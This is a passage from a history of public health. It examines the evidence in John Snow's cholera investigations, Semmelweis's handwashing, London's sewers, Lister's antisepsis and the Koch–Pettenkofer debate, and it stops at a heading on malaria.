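Snow had worked out those precautions from the symptoms of cholera. He was a London general practitioner who specialised in anaesthesia and had studied breathing, so he knew a lot about how inhaled substances affect the body. He published his theory as a pamphlet in August 1849 and spent the next seven years collecting evidence for it.

### A poison that people swallow

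Most epidemic diseases begin with fever, which doctors took as a sign of a poison in the blood. In *On the mode of communication of cholera* (1855), the much longer second edition of his pamphlet, Snow argued that cholera begins in the stomach and bowels. Many patients felt so little general illness that they did not send for a doctor until they were close to collapse.

Snow thought that the loss of fluid explained all the later symptoms. Chemists had found 785 parts of water per 1,000 in healthy blood, but only 733 in the blood of cholera patients. He calculated that the blood would change this much if it lost about a fifth of its weight in the watery fluid that patients pass. He attributed the weak pulse, the cold skin and the breathlessness to the thickened blood. Doctors had also injected a weak salt solution into the veins of collapsed patients, who sat up and seemed well for a time.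 Snow argued that this could not happen if a poison in the blood were depressing the heart.

Snow concluded that the poison acted on the lining of the gut and that people must have swallowed it. It multiplied there, left the body in the stools and reached the next person's mouth. Since it reproduced itself, he thought it must have some structure, "most likely that of a cell".

Cholera's symptoms made it likely that patients had swallowed its cause, but did not prove it. An inhaled substance can also act on a single distant organ, as the anaesthetics Snow gave his patients act on the brain. He also believed that plague and yellow fever spread in the same way as cholera, even though they affect the blood. He was wrong about both, since plague spreads mostly through flea bites and yellow fever mostly through mosquito bites.

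Snow's theory explained who caught cholera in a sickroom. Cholera stools have almost no colour or smell, so people nursing a patient could soil their hands without noticing. Relatives who ate in the room often fell ill, while doctors, who washed their hands and ate elsewhere, usually escaped. Coal miners, who spent eight or nine hours a day underground without privies and ate with unwashed hands, also suffered badly. William Baly objected that miners' wives and children fell ill just as often. Snow replied that they caught the disease at home. He predicted that the men in a family would fall ill a day or two before the women and children, but nobody seems to have checked this.

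The Board of Health had stressed the lack of contact between London's early cases in 1848. Snow pointed out that the first undoubted case was a sailor from Hamburg, who died in a rented room in September, and that the second was the next lodger in the same room.

Contact alone could not explain an epidemic that struck thousands of households, but drinking water could, if sewage carried the poison into it. Snow waited for evidence of this before he published. In the summer of 1849 he investigated an outbreak in Albion Terrace, a row of 17 houses whose cesspools and drains could leak into their shared water supply. According to Eyler, Snow found that water from one of the tanks smelled of the privy and contained bits of food that had passed through the gut.

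### The Broad Street pump

On the night of 31 August 1854, cholera broke out violently around Broad Street in Soho. More than 500 people within 250 yards suffered fatal attacks in ten days. Snow suspected the street's popular pump and investigated the first 83 registered deaths. *John Snow's MCC2 account of the investigations he conducted*, an extract from his book, reports that only ten of the 83 had lived closer to another pump. Five of these came from families who preferred the Broad Street water, and three were children who went to school near the Broad Street pump.

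On 7 September Snow took his findings to the parish authorities, who removed the pump handle the next day. The outbreak was nearly over by then, although the removal is often said to have ended it. New attacks had fallen from 143 on 1 September to 54 on 3 September and 12 on the day the handle was removed. More than three-quarters of the residents of the worst streets had already fled. Snow wrote that it was impossible to decide whether the well still contained the poison by then. The figures do not show that removing the handle saved anyone, though it may have prevented a second wave.

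The better evidence came from people who lived or worked in the same few streets but drank different water:

| Place | People | Drinking water | Cholera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workhouse, Poland Street | 535 inmates | Its own well and a water company | 5 deaths among the inmates |
| Brewery, Broad Street | More than 70 men | Its own well and a water company, but mostly beer | No severe cases |
| Percussion-cap factory, Broad Street | About 200 workers | Tubs filled from the pump | 18 deaths |

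Houses with cholera deaths surrounded the workhouse on three sides. If its inmates had died at the same rate as people in those streets, more than a hundred would have died. The three groups differed in other ways, since the brewers were fit men and the inmates seldom went out, but all breathed the air of the neighbourhood.

A widow in Hampstead had not been near Broad Street for months, but she liked the water from its pump, and a cart brought her a bottle on 31 August. She drank some that day and the next, and died on 2 September. A niece who had drunk it with her went home to Islington and died there. Neither Hampstead nor Islington had any cholera at the time. These were only two deaths, but the air of Soho could hardly have caused them.

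Many doctors found Snow's evidence interesting but unconvincing, as Koch and Denike (2009) note in *Crediting his critics' concerns*. Edmund Parkes, a physician who reviewed Snow's book, pointed out that London had so many wells that almost any outbreak would have one near its centre. Snow had also learned the habits of 67 people who died in the area served by the pump, 61 of whom drank its water, but he had not asked about the living. If nine in ten of their surviving neighbours drank it too, that figure would not be evidence against the pump.

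Snow also tried to explain the deaths of the six people who reportedly never drank the pump water. Pubs mixed it with spirits, coffee shops served it at dinner, and little shops sold it with effervescing powder as sherbet, so the victims might have swallowed some without their families knowing. That was quite possible, but he could have explained any number of exceptions the same way. Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues (1998), in *A Rivalry of Foulness*, praise him for seeking out cases that could have refuted his theory, such as the brewery. He did seek them out, but he judged his rivals' explanations for inconvenient cases more strictly than his own.

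Snow could not show how the poison had got into the well, because workmen who opened it found no hole in the brickwork. The following spring, a parish committee that included him re-examined the well and found that its lining had decayed close to the cesspool of 40 Broad Street. A baby had died in that house on 2 September, probably of cholera, and someone had rinsed the baby's nappies over the cesspool.

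### Two companies in the same streets

Snow was already working on a much larger investigation south of the Thames. In 1849 the Lambeth Company and the Southwark and Vauxhall Company both drew their water from the river in central London. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the tide and of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept its intake at Battersea.

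When cholera returned in 1853, Farr noticed that districts with some Lambeth water had fewer deaths than districts with none, but he did not think this settled the matter. According to *Historiographical Unpacking*, a historian's notes on the investigation, Farr wrote that a decisive test needed two groups of people who lived at the same elevation, had equal space and income, and did the same kinds of work, but drank different water. He doubted that London could provide such groups, because the poorest people on the lowest ground generally had the worst water.

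Snow realised that South London provided a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances, not a researcher, give similar groups different treatment. Years of competition had left two water companies with pipes in the same streets, and a house often had a different supplier from its neighbours. Each company served rich and poor, and most residents had not chosen their supplier or did not know who it was. About 300,000 people lived in the area served by both.

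Snow thought he only had to find out which company supplied the water to each house where someone had died. In August 1854 he began going from door to door. Many tenants could not name their company, so he tested the water with silver nitrate, which reveals salt. Tidal water from Battersea then contained nearly 40 grains of salt per gallon, and water from Thames Ditton about one. He traced the supply for every death in the mixed area up to 26 August. John Whiting, a medical man, covered the districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, and from 27 August Farr had the local registrars take over the whole inquiry.

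Snow published these rates in 1855, as deaths per 10,000 houses supplied:

| Period in 1854 | Southwark and Vauxhall | Lambeth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks, to 5 August | 71 | 5 | 14 |
| First seven weeks, to 26 August | 315 | 37 | 8 to 9 |
| Next seven weeks, to 14 October | 588 | 116 | 5 |

(For the last period Snow printed 537 and 115, but his own counts of deaths and houses give the figures above.)

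Snow expected the ratio to fall. He reasoned that nearly all the poison came through the river water early in the epidemic, but that once people were ill all over South London, they infected relatives and neighbours whatever water those people drank. This is probably right, but the fall is not evidence for his theory, because someone who blamed the air could say that the air was growing more poisonous for everybody.

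A Lambeth customer in Southwark was like a family that keeps its cesspool but pipes in clean water. If cholera came from the air of the street, Lambeth customers should have died at the same rate as neighbours supplied by the other company. Farr's altitude law also predicted equal rates, because both groups lived at the same height. Snow's theory predicted a large difference, so comparing the two groups' death rates could distinguish it from the other two explanations.

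Snow's comparison of neighbouring houses was weaker evidence against Farr's later suggestion that foul water gave off poisonous vapour inside the house, since neighbours did not share a cistern. To separate the effect of drinking the water from that of breathing its vapour, someone would have had to find people who kept Southwark and Vauxhall water at home but drank something else.

### What Snow had not shown

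In April 1855, Parkes identified a serious gap in Snow's evidence in *Review of Snow's Mode of Communication of Cholera*. Eyler explains that Parkes missed it on first reading, then saw that the published rates covered all of each company's customers, including those in districts with only one supplier, and so did not compare neighbours. The Southwark and Vauxhall company alone served Bermondsey and Rotherhithe, which were low-lying and poor, so elevation, income or housing might have produced some of the difference between the companies' rates.

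Snow had intended to compare death rates among neighbours in the mixed streets. He knew how many people had died there under each company, but he could not calculate a rate without knowing how many houses each company supplied there. He hoped to get those numbers during the autumn, but they did not arrive before his book went to press, so he used the totals for each company instead. Readers can easily miss that the book describes a comparison of neighbours but gives the results of a different comparison.

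It does contain a partial answer to Parkes, because Snow also compared each area with itself over time. In the twelve sub-districts that had only Southwark and Vauxhall water, cholera deaths rose from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854. In the sixteen mixed sub-districts, where many households had cleaner water by 1854, they fell from 3,905 to 2,547. Low ground and poor housing cannot easily explain this difference, because they had hardly changed in five years. The comparison assumes that without the cleaner water, deaths in the mixed sub-districts would have risen about as much as in the other twelve. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and Coleman (2020) writes in *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'* that Snow is credited with its first use.

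Parkes's other main objection was that Snow insisted on a single route. In 1832 several people had tasted or drunk cholera stools without becoming ill. Doctors who dissected the dead bathed their hands in the fluid. Neither the people who removed excrement in India nor the washerwomen who handled patients' linen suffered especially. These were reasonable objections when nobody knew how large a dose causes the disease, or that many infected people have no symptoms. Snow answered some of them by pointing to hand-washing, but he had no good explanation for why someone could deliberately drink cholera stools and stay well.

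### The comparison of neighbours

The missing numbers appeared in 1856, in an official report by John Simon. Snow, in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, could finally compare people in the same sub-districts. These are some of his results for the first seven weeks, as deaths per 10,000 people supplied:

| Sub-district | Southwark and Vauxhall | Lambeth |
|---|---|---|
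| London Road | 73 | 7 |
| Trinity, Newington | 51 | 7 |
| Kent Road | 41 | 13 |
| Kennington, part 1 | 40 | 18 |
| Waterloo, part 1 | 25 | 1 |
| All 21 that Snow visited | 47 | 7 |

Southwark and Vauxhall customers died at higher rates wherever the two companies competed. Parkes had been right to worry about the poorer districts, but where people lived mattered far less than which company supplied them. Southwark and Vauxhall customers died at a rate of 59 per 10,000 in the areas Whiting had covered, where the company had almost no competition, and at 47 per 10,000 in the areas Snow visited. The population figures left out streets where nobody had died, but Snow had no reason to think this favoured either company.

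Simon's report found a smaller gap between the companies than Snow had. Over the epidemics of 1853 and 1854, 125 in 10,000 Southwark and Vauxhall customers had died and 37 in 10,000 Lambeth customers, a ratio of about three and a half. For the whole epidemic of 1854, Snow had 160 and 27, a ratio of six. Snow blamed the smaller ratio on Simon's method, which matched lists of deaths with the companies' lists of houses. House numbers in these streets were irregular and often missing, and Snow himself usually had to try two or three doors. Because most of the deaths were in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, most mistakes would move a death from that company to Lambeth, which would shrink the ratio. Simon's careless addresses therefore make his result more impressive, because he found a large difference despite them.

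Snow then used water supply to predict death rates, as Farr had used altitude. He took 160 and 27 as the rates for the two kinds of water and calculated each sub-district's expected rate from its mixture of customers. For Rotherhithe he calculated 160, and the true rate was 159. For Putney he also calculated 160, but the true rate was 17, which is unsurprising because Southwark and Vauxhall supplied only 74 of its 5,280 residents. The method has the same weakness as Farr's, because Snow had derived his two rates from the deaths he was trying to fit. The comparison of neighbours is much stronger evidence.

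Historians still argue over Snow's 1856 paper. Koch and Denike (2006), in *Rethinking John Snow's South London study*, recalculated its results and claimed that Snow had made conceptual and arithmetic errors. Coleman (2020), in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study*, replies that they misread Snow's data, altered the original figures and applied an unsuitable statistical test. By Coleman's analysis, modern methods strongly support Snow's claim that water was the main cause of the differences in mortality.

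Coleman has the better case on the main point, as a rough check shows. In the sub-districts Snow visited, Southwark and Vauxhall supplied about 43% of the two companies' customers, but 84% of the deaths among those customers were in houses it supplied. If the water had made no difference, the company's share of customers would also have been 84%, and no plausible error in the population figures is large enough to explain that gap.

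### The official inquiry

Parliament had replaced Chadwick's Board of Health with a weaker one in August 1854, and the new Board appointed a Committee for Scientific Inquiries. Its members included Farr, Simon, Baly and Neil Arnott. The committee's scientific appendix runs to 352 pages, almost a third of them on the weather, with measurements of wind, fog, air pressure and ozone.

Two of its investigators came close to the cause. The chemist Robert Dundas Thomson drew air from hospital wards through distilled water and found tiny organisms called vibriones only in the air of a full cholera ward. He declined to draw a conclusion from so few trials. The microscopist Arthur Hassall found "myriads of vibriones" in every drop of the cholera stools he examined, almost thirty years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium as the cause of the disease. Hassall saw very few vibriones in healthy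 stools. The organisms could have caused the disease, but he thought that cholera provided ideal conditions for them to multiply.

The committee found no reason to accept Snow's explanation of the Broad Street outbreak. It said there was insufficient evidence that people who drank from the pump had suffered more than those who did not, which was a fair criticism of his count of the dead. But it did not hold its own theory to a comparable standard. It supposed that an unknown ferment moved through the atmosphere and produced poison wherever it met air or water full of organic filth. On this view, the ferment could act in foul water as well as in foul air, so the South London deaths were consistent with the theory. The committee concluded that the distribution of cholera in London was due "less to the water than to the air".

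Paneth and colleagues object that a theory this broad could explain almost any pattern of deaths. But it did imply that dirtier water should be more dangerous, and the Broad Street outbreak was evidence against that. Hassall saw far fewer organisms in the pump's water than in Southwark and Vauxhall's, and local people considered the pump's water pure. Snow also argued from the timing that ordinary sewage was not enough to cause the outbreak. The cesspool had been seeping into the well for months while hundreds of people drank from it every day, with only a few scattered cases nearby. Then someone with cholera used the privy above the cesspool, and more than 500 people fell ill within two or three days.

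John Sutherland, the Board's chief inspector, thought the dispute had little practical importance, because if impure water was dangerous, people should avoid it however it caused harm. *Water Supply in Relation to Health and Disease*, a review of the reports, criticized him for discussing Snow's theory without naming Snow.

Sutherland was right about the water companies, since both theories gave good reason to move an intake away from the sewers, but he was wrong about much else. During the Soho outbreak the authorities spread lime on the streets against vapours, which did not protect people drinking from the pump. A believer in general impurity had no particular reason to distrust clear water from a popular well, to wash his hands after touching a patient's sheets, or to keep one person's stools out of another's drinking water when the river was already filthy. Snow's theory gave reason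 to do all three.

### Old Ford, 1866

Snow died in 1858. When cholera returned in 1866, most of London's medical officers still doubted his theory, but Farr did not. Soon after the epidemic began, his weekly figures showed excess deaths in the area supplied by the East London Waterworks Company. He published the figures and pressed for an investigation of the water.

According to Eyler, the company claimed that it no longer used its reservoir at Old Ford, but investigators found that it had been illegally pumping water from there and that sewage from West Ham's new sewers had contaminated the reservoir. Cholera mortality was extremely high only in this company's area, especially among people who received the Old Ford water. Deaths then fell unusually fast, which Farr attributed to changes the company made after he exposed the problem.

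Farr had pointed to the company before anyone had established where its water came from. The water theory therefore did more than fit figures he already had, because it led to the discovery of a hidden leak. The sudden fall is weaker evidence, because the Broad Street outbreak had also fallen sharply before anyone disabled the pump.

In his report Farr still listed four routes for cholera: personal contact, air, sewer vapour and water. He now estimated that the first three together had caused no more than five deaths per 10,000 people across London, and that water had determined the course of the epidemic. He had moved away from Liebig's chemistry and towards Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation. He supposed that cholera came from tiny particles in patients' stools, and over the next few years he described these particles more and more as living things. The *Lancet*, a leading medical journal,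 credited him with making the case for water irresistible.

Farr nevertheless kept a modified form of his altitude law. Snow had called the fit between altitude and mortality a "remarkable coincidence", but Farr never accepted this because he believed that such a regular statistical law must reveal something fundamental about the disease.

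## Sewers, antisepsis and the spread of germ theory, 1847 to 1892

Farr could change his mind about the cause of cholera and keep most of his advice, because drains and clean water suited both his old theory and his new one. Other measures that people now associate with germs also began before germ theory, as attempts to remove decaying matter or its smell.

### Two maternity clinics in Vienna

From about 1840 the General Hospital in Vienna trained medical students in one maternity clinic and midwives in another. Women in both died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, but far more died in the students' clinic. Many physicians blamed some influence in the atmosphere. Ignaz Semmelweis, who became an assistant in the students' clinic in 1846, objected that the atmosphere should have affected both clinics equally. He tried changing the position in which women gave birth, and he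 asked the priest not to ring his bell on the way to the dying in case it frightened the other patients, but neither change helped.

In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. The damage inside Kolletschka's body looked like the damage in the women who had died, and Semmelweis concluded that particles from corpses had poisoned them all. Students and doctors often came to the labour ward from the dissecting room, but the midwives did no dissections. Soap left the smell of corpses on the hands, so from mid-May Semmelweis made everyone wash in a chlorine solution, which removed it.

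Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the death rates in the students' clinic from the figures he published:

| Period | Women | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 (washing began mid-month) | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
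| June 1847 to February 1849 | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

The death rate was already low in the winter before the washing began, which complicates the case that washing reduced it. Semmelweis pointed out that another assistant, Breit, had been in charge in those months, and that Breit and his students rarely took part in autopsies. Deaths rose again after Semmelweis, who dissected regularly, returned in late March. His explanation implied that he had infected many of the women himself. He thought of it afterwards, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction, but it fits the timing well.

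The midwives' clinic is a better check, because it had not needed to change its practice. Between 1841 and 1846, 7.6% of newborns died in the students' clinic and 3.8% in the midwives' clinic. In 1848, the only full year of washing, the figures were 4.2% and 3.2%. Among mothers the gap closed, with 1.3% dying in each clinic that year. The clinics admitted women at different times of the week, so their patients should have been fairly similar, although healthier women who knew the students' clinic's reputation tried to avoid it. The students' clinic had also sent many sick women to other wards, and its figures left out those who died there. Stang and colleagues calculated that these transfers would have had to remove another 360 deaths from the clinic's 1848 figures to cancel the improvement, eight times the number it recorded.

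Semmelweis was right that doctors' hands carried the cause of childbed fever, but he thought the cause was decaying matter. In October 1847 the staff examined a woman with a foul, discharging cancer of the womb and then examined other patients, many of whom died. Since no corpse was involved, he extended his theory to decaying matter from living patients. This was a useful revision because it led him to have the staff wash between examinations as well. The usual cause of childbed fever is a streptococcus, a bacterium that also lives in throats, but his theory gave no reason to suspect a doctor who had a sore throat and had touched nothing rotten.

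Semmelweis's colleagues first read about the washing in late 1847, when a supporter published results that included the bad autumn. Levy, a Copenhagen professor, replied that such tiny traces could not kill anyone and that deaths had fallen by chance. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, argue that doctors would have accepted the washing more readily if it had been presented without the theory, as a procedure that worked. Many did adopt it while rejecting the theory. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, an 1852 notice, credited Semmelweis with proving a different claim, that attendants carry the disease from patient to patient.

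Semmelweis's theory gave the staff a reason to wash their hands carefully and a way to know when to do it. His successors in Vienna rejected the theory but kept handwashing as the official rule. In 1854 the death rate in the students' clinic reached 9.1%, and Semmelweis suspected that his successors had let the students neglect their handwashing.

### The Great Stink

In London, a smell led to action on sewage after years of argument had failed to. Joseph Bazalgette, chief engineer of the Metropolitan Board of Works, a new authority for the whole capital, had planned large sewers to intercept sewage from the old ones before it reached the Thames and carry it east of the city. Halliday describes more than two years of deadlock over where to discharge the sewage and who should pay. The minister responsible twice rejected the plan because the tide could bring sewage back. His advisers then proposed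 outfalls about fifteen miles further downstream, at more than twice the cost.

In June 1858 the heat made the Thames stink so badly that members of Parliament fled their library with handkerchiefs to their noses. The government introduced a bill on 15 July, and it became law on 2 August. The act let the Metropolitan Board of Works borrow £3 million and build the sewer outfalls where it chose.

According to *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health*, people of all classes had predicted pestilence, but it did not come. *Do Bad Smells Cause Disease?* quotes a medical report on the customs officers who worked on and beside the river, and who must have breathed more of the stench than almost anyone. During the four hot months of 1858, they had fewer bowel complaints than the average for the same months of the previous three years. If miasma theory were right, they should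 have had more. The theory's defenders could say that foul air caused disease only when something else triggered it, but they could say the same whenever a stench did no harm.

*The Thames*, a journal article from July 1858, made a better forecast. It explained that even a very dirty river would not produce cholera unless someone brought the poison to it, and that the main danger was fever among people who drank river water.

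Bazalgette's sewers discharged at Barking and Crossness, well downstream of the water companies' intakes. Parliament had worried about the smell drifting back to London, not about the intakes, but any outfall far enough downstream to keep the smell away also kept sewage away from the drinking water. The sewers were only partly responsible for the cleaner supply, because an Act of 1852 had already made the companies stop taking household water from the tidal Thames by 1855. The outbreak of 1866 struck a district that the new sewers did not yet serve, but it came from a contaminated reservoir.

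Bazalgette did not claim to understand how drains prevented disease, but he told fellow engineers in 1865 that the places where disease had spread most easily became quite free of it once properly drained, "however occult might be the connection".

### Carbolic acid and the surgeon

Carbolic acid, a product of coal tar, also came into surgery through its use on sewage. In 1864 Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, read that a small amount of it had stopped the smell from land irrigated with Carlisle's sewage and had killed the parasites of cattle that grazed there. In *The Collected Papers of Joseph, Baron Lister* (1909), he explains that he was already studying why wounds produce pus, and that he saw a use for the acid in compound fractures, in which an open wound leads to the broken bone. These fractures often killed people, while fractures under unbroken skin hardly ever did.

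Surgeons knew that blood exposed to air putrefies. Lister learned why from the French chemist Louis Pasteur, who had boiled broth in flasks with long, bent necks. Air could reach the broth, but dust settled in the bend, and the broth stayed fresh. Pasteur concluded that living germs on the dust, rather than gases in the air, cause decay.

Lister thought that chest injuries also showed that germs in the air, rather than its gases, caused putrefaction. When a broken rib punctures a lung, air leaks into the space around the lung, but the blood there does not putrefy as it does when a wound opens the chest from outside. The gases are the same in both cases, so Lister reasoned that the narrow, moist airways had filtered out the germs in the first. This was a good argument against blaming the gases but weaker evidence for germs in the air, since whatever had pierced the skin could have carried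 them in.

Lister's first attempt with carbolic acid, in March 1865, failed. In August an eleven-year-old boy came in with a broken leg after a cart ran over it, and the house surgeon covered the wound with lint soaked in the acid. After six weeks the bones had joined, with no deep infection. Other surgeons had used carbolic acid before Lister, as Simpson pointed out in 1867 in *Note on the History of Carbolic Acid and Its Compounds in Surgery*. Pasteur's work gave Lister a reason to apply it systematically, to kill the germs already in a wound and keep others out.

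Of Lister's 35 amputation patients in 1864 and 1866, 16 died. From 1867 to 1869, when he was using his antiseptic system, 6 of 40 died. He admitted that these numbers were too small for a satisfactory comparison. Chance would seldom produce such a difference, but other things could have changed between the two periods. Lister had begun to save crushed hands and feet that he would once have amputated, so his later amputations were for worse injuries, which probably raised the later death rate.

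Lister's wards lay beside a burial ground, and he had grown careless about the air in them. He sometimes put two children in one bed, let the nurses keep only one of the two ventilating fires lit in summer, and went three years without the annual cleaning. According to miasma theory, the patients should have got worse, but blood poisoning and hospital gangrene almost disappeared.

Lister still thought bad air was dangerous, but he decided that it came from the patients' own sores, and he dressed even healing sores to stop them smelling. Later he sprayed carbolic acid into the air over his operations. He publicly gave up the spray in 1890, having found that germs in the air mattered far less than those on hands and instruments.

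In 1875 Lister told surgeons that they could use his methods without believing in germs. Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, quotes a footnote in which Lister considers a non-living ferment that multiplies, much like the one Farr had imagined. Lister wrote that such a ferment would require exactly the same precautions, so disagreement about theory did not affect the practice. This is true of the dressings, but it also means that their success could not show that the ferment was alive.

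Antisepsis spread slowly, and many surgeons adopted only parts of it. Thomas Nunneley of Leeds wrote that his colleagues had tried the method and abandoned it. One of those colleagues, Pridgin Teale, told Lister that they trusted it as much as ever and that any failures probably came from not following Lister's rules. Physicians had long excused failed bleedings in much the same way. The excuse was more reasonable for antisepsis, because Lister published his rules in detail and other surgeons could follow them and count the results.

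### What Koch added

Filippo Pacini described the curved cholera bacterium in Florence in 1854, the year of the Broad Street outbreak, but few doctors took notice. *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae* attributes this partly to the general belief in miasma. Hassall had seen similar organisms in London and supposed that cholera merely helped them multiply. Neither man could rule this out with a microscope alone, because seeing an organism in a sick person does not prove that it caused the illness.

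The German physician Robert Koch set out criteria for showing that an organism causes a disease. The organism should be present in every case of the disease and absent from people who do not have it. The investigator should grow it in a pure culture, with nothing else from the patient's body. The culture should then cause the disease in a healthy animal, from which the investigator should recover the same organism. Pure culture was the great advance on Lister's argument because each time the investigator transfers a speck of growth to fresh food, any other material from the patient becomes more dilute, until practically none is left that could explain the disease.

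In August 1883 the German government sent Koch to study cholera in Egypt. The epidemic there was fading, so he went on to Calcutta. He found the same comma-shaped bacterium in the bodies of cholera victims and in a water tank, and had grown it in pure culture by 7 January 1884, according to *Robert Koch*, a short history of his work. But he could not reliably give cholera to animals. Investigators also found the bacterium in healthy people, so it did not meet his first criterion for proving that a microbe causes a disease.

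Semmelweis had met a similar problem in 1849, when most but not all of the rabbits he infected developed childbed fever. He concluded that decaying matter was necessary for the disease but not always sufficient. The same distinction rescued Koch's theory, since nobody gets cholera without the bacterium but many people who swallow it stay well.

This was a real retreat, since a theory that allows for infection without illness is harder to refute. But the theory now also implied that some people who feel well pass cholera bacteria in their stools, which laboratories could check. Such carriers would explain why Chadwick's Board of Health had found no contact between the scattered cases of 1848.

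### Pettenkofer and the soil

Max von Pettenkofer, a Munich chemist who founded the experimental study of hygiene, thought Koch's explanation far too simple. He accepted that a germ, which he called *x*, was involved, but argued that an epidemic also required a local condition, *y*, and susceptible people, *z*. He believed that *y* depended on the soil, especially its moisture. His 1881 address, *Sanitary Relations of the Soil*, traced the subject back to Hippocrates on air, water and earth.

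Pettenkofer had good reasons for this view. Travellers carried cholera to many towns that never had an epidemic, and a town that suffered one year might escape the next. A germ alone did not obviously explain either fact. But he could not say what *y* was, and if the only sign of *y* is that an epidemic follows, no epidemic can count against the theory. *Cholera*, a report on the German debate, records that he admitted he could not specify how dry or wet the ground had to be. *On Some Points Connected with Cholera* objected that the disease occurred both in parts of western India where water lay 800 feet down and in Bengal, where it lay a foot or two below the surface.

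Pettenkofer's theory still led to good advice. He wanted to keep waste out of the ground, and Munich built sewers and piped in clean spring water from the hills. Typhoid had been common in the city but became rare. Pettenkofer credited the cleaner soil, but the sewers also kept excrement out of wells, and the spring water replaced the wells, so Koch's theory predicted the same improvement.

On 7 October 1892, aged 73, Pettenkofer drank a culture of cholera bacteria, after taking bicarbonate to neutralise his stomach acid. Burnett, in *Ingestion / The X Factor*, describes the dose as enough to kill a village. Pettenkofer had only mild diarrhoea. He took this as proof that the germ could not cause cholera by itself.

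Pettenkofer's one mild illness proves very little, and he may have had some immunity from an attack decades earlier. He did show that swallowing the bacterium does not always cause severe cholera, but Koch's theory already had to allow for that. The experiment gave no evidence that soil played a part in the disease.

### Hamburg and Altona

That same month, a ten-week cholera epidemic was ending in Hamburg. It had begun in August 1892. More than half of those infected died, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Cholera Epidemic in Hamburg (1892)*.

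Hamburg ran into two neighbouring towns, Altona and Wandsbek, so that the three practically formed one city. As Koch explained in *Professor Koch on the Bacteriological Diagnosis of Cholera, Water-Filtration and Cholera*, the main difference between them was their water:

| Town | Source of water | Sand filters | Cholera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | River Elbe, above the city | No | Severe |
| Altona | River Elbe, below the city | Yes | Hardly any, apart from cases brought from Hamburg |
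| Wandsbek | A lake with little exposure to sewage | Yes | Hardly any, apart from cases brought from Hamburg |

Along one street on the border, people on the Hamburg side caught cholera but those on the Altona side did not. The Hamburger Platz, a crowded group of workers' houses that belonged to Hamburg but got its water from Altona, had no cholera, although the Hamburg houses around it had many cases. Koch called this "a kind of experiment, which performed itself". He made the same comparison that Snow had made in South London, but against different opponents. The two sides of the street shared their weather, air and soil, so neither miasma nor Pettenkofer's *y* could explain the difference.

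The contrast also counted against the idea that filth itself makes water dangerous. Altona took its water from the Elbe after nearly 800,000 people had discharged their sewage into it. Sand filters hold back particles but hardly change what is dissolved in the water. Koch stressed that a layer of mud on top of the sand traps most of the particles. Altona's filtered water therefore still contained most of the dissolved filth but few of the bacteria.

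Germ theory was also a much better guide than smell for running the filters. Koch wanted at least 30 centimetres of sand, a flow of no more than about 100 millimetres an hour, and the mud left undisturbed. Badly filtered water could still look clear in a tumbler, but a bacteriologist could detect a failing filter by counting the colonies that grew from a sample.

Pettenkofer replied that unfiltered water had carried dirt into Hamburg's houses and soil, making conditions there suitable for the germ. Koch answered that the water added very little dirt compared with what people and animals produced every day, and that Hamburg was one of the best-drained cities in the world. Hamburg's good drainage is also awkward for the older sanitary reformers, because the city had the sewers and piped water that Chadwick had wanted for every town. Once cholera bacteria got into the river near the intake,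 the pipes carried them to the whole city.

Koch overstated his case a little when he called the result irrefutable. He left out the Altona cases he thought had come from Hamburg, and identifying those was a matter of judgment. But Altona soon had its own outbreak. *The Book World of Medicine and Science*, a journal column of December 1893, reports that investigators traced it to a filter that had frozen and stopped holding back bacteria. This is better evidence than the summer's contrast, because Altona lost its protection when the filter failed, though its soil had not changed.

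### Keeping the drains

Koch expected that even his opponents would now filter their water. He wrote that people could disagree about the explanation and still arrive at the same practical measures. This made it easy to adopt germ theory a piece at a time. The term covered several independent views. Lister thought germs made wounds putrefy, Pettenkofer thought germs needed the right soil to cause disease, and Koch thought particular species each caused a particular disease. A doctor could believe that living germs made wounds putrefy and still blame fevers on sewer gas.

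*Abandoning the Realism Debate* describes the change in Britain as a slow evolution in which germ theory absorbed parts of the zymotic theory, until none of the original parts were left. Farr's gradual move from chemical poisons to living ones fits this description.

Sanitary reformers had even less to give up when they accepted germ theory. John Simon, who had once flushed the City of London's sewers into the Thames, came to describe cholera as one of the "excremental diseases". Drains were still worth building, but now because they removed infected people's excrement. Clearing stinking heaps of vegetable refuse became less urgent, and even clear, pleasant-tasting water needed testing.

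The soil theory survived in Munich and came up in at least one trial. In 1901 typhoid struck Gelsenkirchen, an industrial town in the Ruhr, where 3,231 people fell ill and 350 died, according to *The institutionalisation of infection prevention and control in Germany*. Prosecutors suspected that the waterworks had been adding polluted river water to the supply, and in 1904 they put its managers on trial. Koch and Rudolf Emmerich, a pupil of Pettenkofer, both appeared as expert witnesses. The two theories no longer had the same practical consequences, because if typhoid came from the soil, the managers had not caused it.

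## Mosquito fevers and the rejection of bad air, 1717 to the 2020s

Malaria takes its name from the Italian *mala aria*, bad air. For centuries people who lived near marshes suffered from fevers, and physicians blamed vapours rising from the warm mud. They recommended draining the marshes, which often worked. At the end of the nineteenth century, the United States Army applied much the same theory to yellow fever in Havana by cleaning the city, but the disease got worse. Mosquitoes spread both diseases, but the species that carry malaria breed in different places from the one that carried yellow fever in Havana.

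### Draining the marshes

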